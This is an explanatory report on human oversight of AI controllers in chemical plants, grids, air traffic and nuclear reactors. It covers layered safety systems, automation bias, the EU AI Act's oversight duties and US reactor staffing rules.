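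In May 2026 the regulator Havtil audited Yggdrasil's safety functions and how people and technology work together in its control room, noting that the onshore arrangement changes working processes and lines of responsibility. In a separate audit of Munin, one of the unstaffed platforms, Havtil found six breaches of the rules. One concerned how Aker BP sets and verifies requirements for barrier functions, the systems that prevent accidents or limit their effects. Aker BP had more to do to show that these systems would work, though the breach does not mean they would have failed.

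### The safety system behind the controller

At ENEOS, Sakura said, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Process plants usually have several layers of protection. Limits on the controller keep it from setting a valve to an extreme position. Alarms alert an operator when a reading drifts too far. Interlocks block an action unless certain conditions hold, for example by preventing a pump from starting while its outlet is closed. The last layer before fire protection and emergency crews is a safety instrumented system, which shuts down part of the plant when a reading passes a fixed limit.

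An independent safety system needs its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process. If the AI keeps adding heat to a column while the pressure rises, the safety system cuts off the heat at the set pressure, whatever the AI commands. It does not depend on how the AI works, so retraining the AI does not change it.

If the controller pushes the plant past a safe limit f times a year, and the safety system independently fails to respond with probability p, an uncontrolled event happens f × p times a year on average. ENEOS had four years without problems, which makes a rate above about 0.75 problems a year unlikely. At that rate, if every problem were dangerous and the safety system failed once in 100 times, there would be 0.0075 uncontrolled events a year, or one in about 133 years.

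Shared parts weaken this. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases the controller goes wrong because of a faulty sensor that the safety system also uses. The safety system then misses all of those, and the rate becomes

0.75 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.082 a year

or one event in about 12 years. Replacing the shared sensor would do far more good than improving the AI by a few per cent.

With the same figures and a fully independent safety system, an operator who caught half of the AI's dangerous errors would reduce the rate from one event in 133 years to one in about 267. Without the operator, a safety system that failed once in 1,000 times would reduce it to one in 1,333 years. The operator matters most when a shared sensor has misled both the AI and the safety system, because a person can compare it with other readings. A working safety system also turns a potential accident into a shutdown, which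 lowers M, the harm from a missed error in the formula for expected harm, and so weakens the case for checking every action.

A safety system offers no protection against errors that stay inside its limits. An AI could waste steam for months or make a slightly impure product without triggering it. Software that saves energy may also run the plant closer to a limit than a cautious operator would, so the safety system acts more often. A plant could detect this by comparing the number of shutdowns and near misses before and after the change. Yokogawa and ENEOS report stable operation but do not give these counts.

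### Why a plant is easier than airspace or a grid

Full automation also needs enough time for a fallback to work. If the liquid level in a tank is 20 percentage points below its limit and rises by one point a minute, it reaches the limit in 20 minutes. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute, so if they are 35 miles apart, they reach the five-mile minimum separation in two minutes. In that time, a controller has to notice that the software has failed, understand the traffic, and get a pilot to respond.

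The system must also have a safe state to go to. Operators can usually stop feeding and heating a distillation column. A data centre cannot turn off its cooling without overheating the servers, but it can return to the old controller, and any extra cooling only uses more energy. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Disconnecting one power line to protect it can overload neighbouring lines, as happened in Ohio in 2003, and shutting down the whole grid would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

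Railways are closer to chemical plants in this respect, because a train can stop at a red signal. This helps explain why British signallers can let software set most routes.

Some chemical processes are harder to shut down safely than the column at Yokkaichi, because their reactions go on producing heat after the feed stops and have to be cooled. Stopping can also be expensive. Koch writes that one mistake in shutting down or restarting an offshore field can lose up to a week of production. A company might then be tempted to set wider limits to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which would leave less time to act once a limit is crossed.

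The ENEOS engineers also kept their first case easy by leaving the conventional controllers alone wherever those worked well and looking for a process with useful data, a clear goal and frequent manual work. Their success with two valves is weak evidence of how well an AI would run a whole plant, where one adjustment can disturb equipment far away.

### Operators behind a working controller

The published results from ENEOS and the data centres cover energy, quality and stability, but not the operators' catch rate, their wrong-override rate, or how well they can still do the work by hand. They also include little information on what happens when the AI is wrong. Luo and colleagues describe limit violations and automatic handovers but do not measure how people responded to them.

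ENEOS probably had a chance to collect some of this evidence. If the AI recommended new settings every 15 minutes in the six-month advisory phase, operators judged about 17,500 recommendations. With a record of the ones they rejected, ENEOS could have replayed them on the plant's simulator to see how many rejections were right. It could also have tested the accepted ones for errors that the operators missed. From these results, ENEOS could have estimated what it lost, if anything, by removing the approval step.

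Operators' skill may matter more as the staff change. ENEOS said it wanted AI control partly because experienced operators were retiring. Their replacements will never have run the valves by hand. Plant staff say that people can learn from watching the AI, which sometimes moves the valves in ways no person would think of, and Google's operators also reported learning from their AI. If Bainbridge was right that understanding comes from acting, operators may learn less from watching than they believe.

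ENEOS could use its simulator to test whether operators notice a failure and take over from the AI. Operators would supervise the AI through an ordinary shift, and at some point the level reading would freeze while the real level kept rising. The company could record how long each operator took to notice, whether they stopped the AI without phoning for permission, and how steadily they controlled the column by hand. Comparing operators who had worked the valves before 2022 with those who joined later would show whether the newer ones need separate training before the plant relies on them to take over.

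## Rules that require a person in charge: EU law and reactor staffing

The ENEOS engineers could remove the approval step once they trusted their software, but elsewhere the law limits that choice. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, but mostly does not specify how much those people must do. US nuclear rules set how many licensed people must be on shift at a reactor.

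### Which control rooms the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product that EU law already regulates or a safety component of one, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

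| Control room | How AI there becomes high-risk | When the human-oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid, data centre | Through Annex III, if it is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Chemical plant | As a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Railway, air traffic | Through rail and aviation law | When those laws include them |

The EU AI Act applies most clearly to grid companies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), only a small part of the Act applies to products such as rail systems and civil aircraft, because lawmakers chose to write AI requirements into each sector's own law. For an air traffic service, the European aviation agency's levels of AI authority may matter more than the Act.

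The Commission's draft interprets the Annex III entry narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the entry covers software only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and is used by a company that its government has designated as a "critical entity". The draft classifies AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or load distribution as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid while other systems handle safety.

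If FirstEnergy's alarm program had used AI, it would probably have been high-risk under this reading. Tools that advise on congestion are harder to classify. TenneT's GridOptions uses no trained model, so it might not count as AI, but a learning agent that recommended the same switching actions would. The agent's maker could argue that it only optimises the grid, and that operators and protective equipment keep the grid safe. The counterargument is that a bad switching action can overload a line.

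Lawmakers changed the wording in July 2026, after the Commission had published its draft guidelines. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That seems to favour treating the switching adviser as high-risk, at least where a blackout could hurt people. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

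The same law postponed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, which had been due to comply by 2 August 2026. McCann FitzGerald says systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030, although Mondaq finds their position unclear. A private grid company that installs an AI adviser in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the oversight duties, but it could lose the exemption if retraining the model counts as a significant change in design.

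### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in 2026. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the company that uses the system.

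The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies and malfunctions. For an alarm system, this should include knowing that the absence of alarms can mean either that the grid is normal or that the alarm system has failed. FirstEnergy's operators had no reliable way to tell the two apart.

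They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The clause applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, so it fits advisory AI better than closed-loop control.

Another clause requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, with whatever tools are available. An operator who sees "92%" beside a switching plan needs to know whether it is the predicted load on a line or the software's confidence score for the plan.

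The people overseeing the system must be free to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In a control room, they can do this only if they have enough time. An operator has time to reject a plan for tomorrow, but reversing a switching action may not help once the neighbouring lines have failed.

Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene, or to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Switching off an AI that balances the flows on a grid does not relieve an overloaded line, so a provider would need a fallback like the older controllers in Google's data centres.

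None of these clauses requires a person to approve each action. Advisory AI, a veto arrangement and full automation with a stop button could all comply if the oversight suits the risk. The Act is stricter about one use outside control rooms, identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because experiments have found that teams are as prone to automation bias as individuals.

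### The duties of the company that uses the AI

The provider cannot choose who oversees the system, so the Act gives the deployer duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Before using the system at work, it must inform workers and their representatives.

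The requirement of authority addresses a problem seen at Yokkaichi, where operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. An operator who already knows she may stop it doesn't lose minutes asking. But formal authority is not enough without suitable training. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which operators of Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the problem to training that put too little emphasis on checking the classification independently, and to the organisation as well as the crews.

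The Act's general duty to teach staff about AI is weaker. Since the 2026 amendments, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still assign competent overseers to high-risk systems.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, six months of logs will contain three or four errors, too few to show whether operators are becoming worse at catching them. To find out, a company would have to keep the logs for years.

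A deployer must also report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths, serious harm to property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A blackout that engineers repair by evening may not be irreversible. Unless it did serious harm in some other way, the company might not have to report it as a serious incident, even though other grid companies could learn from it.

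### What awareness does to behaviour

The Berlin experiments suggest that a provider would achieve little by trying to meet the clause on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training. Many students in those experiments followed the aid's wrong advice despite a warning that it could fail.

Professionals also behave differently from how they expect to. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator. Their answers to a questionnaire about automation bias would not have predicted this.

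Explanations may not help much either. In a study of clinicians judging written cases, an accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its output, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below their baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Such explanations could help a provider argue that it had met the clause on interpreting the output, without making people much better at rejecting wrong advice.

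Two other measures have better support: letting people experience the aid's failures, as the Berlin group did, and making individuals feel personally accountable for the result. Stein reports experiments in which people who had internalised that accountability were less likely to follow wrong advice or miss what the machine missed. Merely complying with procedures did not give the same protection. This is a problem for a legal rule, because an inspector can check a signature much more easily than whether someone feels responsible.

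*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. A provider can design a clear display, but it cannot stop a grid company from giving one operator three screens and two telephones. In the laboratory, heavy workload of that kind is one of the main conditions for complacency.

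### What a provider would have to measure

The Act does not define "effective" oversight in numbers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and that compliance tests will be complex. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request technical standards without undue delay.

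One possible standard would require the operator's check to produce better outcomes than the AI's decisions alone. By the formula for the pair's error, that depends on the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. A provider could measure both by testing operators in simulated shifts with planted errors.

The rate at which operators wrongly override correct decisions is harder to measure than the rate at which they catch errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and operators catch 24 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. Suppose they also wrongly override 5 of 1,000 correct decisions, a rate of 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.16% to 1.2%. If the true override rate is at the bottom of that range, operators need to catch only 16% of the AI's errors for the check to reduce errors overall. If it is at the top, even catching every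 error would not be enough. The provider would need to test operators on roughly 13,000 correct decisions to show that the check reduces the number of errors.

Weighing the harm makes the test easier. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, operators need to catch only about 12% of errors even at the top of the range, so the smaller test is enough. A provider would therefore have to justify its estimate of the harm as carefully as its measurements.

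A test before the sale cannot show how operators will behave two years later. Stein recommends that organisations track how often people accept or change the AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they check them, and how many planted errors they catch in blind tests. If operators change fewer recommendations over time, they may be checking less carefully, or the AI may have improved. If they still catch as many planted errors as before, their checking has probably not declined.

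### The dispute over oversight as a legal safeguard

Critics think that legislators rely on a human check that often does not work. Wilson and colleagues draw on Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, who argues that oversight policies assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, such policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. Another problem is that the EU's data protection law grants certain rights only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing", which gives companies a reason to add a person who has no effect on the decision.

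Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the system and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. The nearest equivalent for a control room is a regulator that requires simulator results before a plant may use the software.

Article 14's human oversight requirement particularly covers risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. Oversight is therefore one of several layers of protection, and it can be useful even if imperfect, as long as the other layers do not depend on it. It also gives a named person the right to stop a system and makes it easier to find out afterwards who knew what, even if the operator is not good at catching rare errors.

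These arguments support requiring a way to stop the software more strongly than they support relying on a person to check each recommendation. The critics' objection matters most where a company cuts other protections because an operator is there, for example by accepting a less accurate model or leaving out an independent safety system. Article 14 doesn't allow that, but a regulator without measurements of the operators' performance would find it hard to show that they hadn't made up for the missing protection.

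### Licensed operators and minimum crews at US reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows only operators it has licensed, and supervised trainees, to move the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. For a site with one operating reactor, the standard rule requires at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. A senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls.

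Licence candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, which normally includes a simulator. Licensed operators then take a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years and includes an annual operating test. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. Shifts keep them familiar with the plant, but most of their emergency practice has to come from simulator sessions, because quiet shifts provide none.

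The NRC also reviews how control room designers divided the work between people and machines. According to Stein's summary, its guide, NUREG-0711, requires designers to justify what they automate, evaluate the monitoring this leaves to people, and demonstrate that operators can take manual control when the automation fails. Near the end of the design process, crews work through normal operation and emergencies on a simulator that reproduces the new control room. Evaluators examine how the plant behaved, whether the crew completed its tasks in time, and the crew's workload and situation awareness. If a crew fails, the designers have to find out why and correct the design.

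This is stronger evidence than a statement that operators know about automation bias, because somebody has watched them work. But even if ten crews all handle a scenario successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The crews also expect trouble, as they did in the Halden experiments with licensed operators.

### Fewer operators for smaller reactors

Developers of small modular reactors want to change the required number of operators because a fixed minimum is a greater burden for small plants. Four licensed people on shift is one for every 250 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but one for every 12.5 megawatts at a 50-megawatt reactor. The standard table of crew sizes also does not cover control rooms that run more than two reactors.

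*Addressing work design in future operations of advanced nuclear reactors* (Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh, 2024) describes a concept in which three operators are responsible for up to 12 reactors. The researchers compared it with a conventional plant by studying the documentation of both with two process experts. From this comparison, they predict that operators will have better access to information and more help from automation, but also higher cognitive demands, conflicting roles, less varied work and less support from colleagues. They plan simulator experiments at Halden, but acknowledge that these can only show short-term effects.

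The NRC allowed one control room to run up to 12 of the small reactors designed by the US company NuScale, with far fewer people per reactor than its standard staffing table requires. It did so after the company had tested crews on a simulator.

Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors, would make such arrangements easier to obtain. Under the version the NRC published for comment in October 2024, a company could propose its own staffing plan for a plant, supported by analysis, instead of seeking an exemption from a fixed staffing table. Plants whose safety did not depend on operators' actions could use operators with a simpler kind of licence. In May 2025 a presidential order gave the agency 18 months to revise its regulations as a whole, so the 2024 text is a guide to the direction of the rules but not to their final wording.

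The main argument for smaller crews is that a small reactor produces less heat after shutdown, and many designs remove it by natural circulation, without pumps or operator action. If such a plant can stay safe for days without intervention, an operator has less to do in an emergency and more time to do it. A larger crew might then add little except more people monitoring automation that rarely fails, which people do badly.

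The opposing argument is that the reactors may not fail one at a time. An earthquake or the loss of the grid could affect all 12 at once. If each then needed ten minutes of checking, an operator with four reactors would not start on the last for half an hour. The delay is harmless if the reactor is safe without help, but could be dangerous if an earthquake had damaged its cooling. A smaller crew also has fewer people who might notice something wrong. The case for a small crew therefore depends on evidence that the passive cooling works under the conditions most likely to overload the operators.

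Some developers propose running very small reactors from a distant control centre, or without continuous human monitoring. Remote operation would let one crew serve reactors at several mines or remote settlements that could never support their own crews. It would also make each plant depend on a communications link, so the reactor must be able to shut itself down and stay safe if the link fails. As on an unstaffed oil platform, someone would have to travel to the site to turn a valve by hand. An autonomous reactor would need nearly perfect control software unless it had the same ability to shut down safely, in which case software errors would mostly reduce electricity output.

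The NRC has not yet decided how it will treat AI in these roles. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that the agency needed to understand what an applicant's AI does, "what evidence it supports and how it could fail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She said the agency was evaluating where its regulatory approach might need to change.

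### AI for nuclear paperwork

In 2026, staff at US nuclear plants use AI mostly to work with documents. They use it to search manuals and licensing files, draft routine text, and sort condition reports, in which workers record anything wrong at the plant, from a leaking valve to a missing label. The software has no access to the plant's controls. The Diablo Canyon plant in California was an early user, introducing an AI tool for document search in late 2024.

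Sorting reports can still affect safety, because a fault that the software ranks as minor may wait months for a repair. Suppose workers file 10,000 reports a year, 50 of them about serious problems, and the software ranks two of those 50 as minor. A supervisor who rereads 500 of the roughly 9,900 reports ranked as minor has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. Planting a few serious reports among the others would test the software more efficiently and show whether the supervisor notices them.

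The NRC uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant and an in-house tool called SimplifAI, and is exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections. Carusone said that staff must know how to check the output, challenge it, and recognise when human judgement must prevail. The US Department of Energy has run an experiment on using AI to shorten licence applications, and is funding a three-year project to speed up work from manufacturing to licensing and operations.

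Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, worries that reviewers of AI-assisted safety analyses will show automation bias too. A reviewer may overlook a hazard because the software did not flag it, or accept a wrong conclusion because the software reached it first. In medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6% to 11% of cases. Direct evidence from nuclear reviews is scarce because the tools are new, and Stein presents the paper as a warning about problems not yet observed there.

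Unlike control room operators, reviewers have months instead of minutes, must write down their reasons, and pass their work to other reviewers. But each of these advantages can become a formality. A reviewer can copy the AI's reasoning into the record, and each person in the chain may assume that someone else has checked it. Reviewers who rarely work without the AI may also lose the skill they need to find its errors.

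For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's conclusion. This takes time, so it would apply only where an undetected error could do serious harm. Stein also recommends regular review exercises without AI and a named person responsible for each judgement.

A first assessment without AI is more valuable if the applicant and the regulator use similar software. Suppose the applicant's AI leaves out a hazard in one analysis in 100. If the regulator's AI misses one in ten of those omissions, one analysis in 1,000 gets past both tools with a hazard missing. If both tools use the same model and so tend to miss the same hazards, the regulator's tool might miss eight in ten omissions, and eight analyses in 1,000 would get past both. A reviewer who had already listed the hazards from the plant's drawings would have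 a chance of noticing the missing one.
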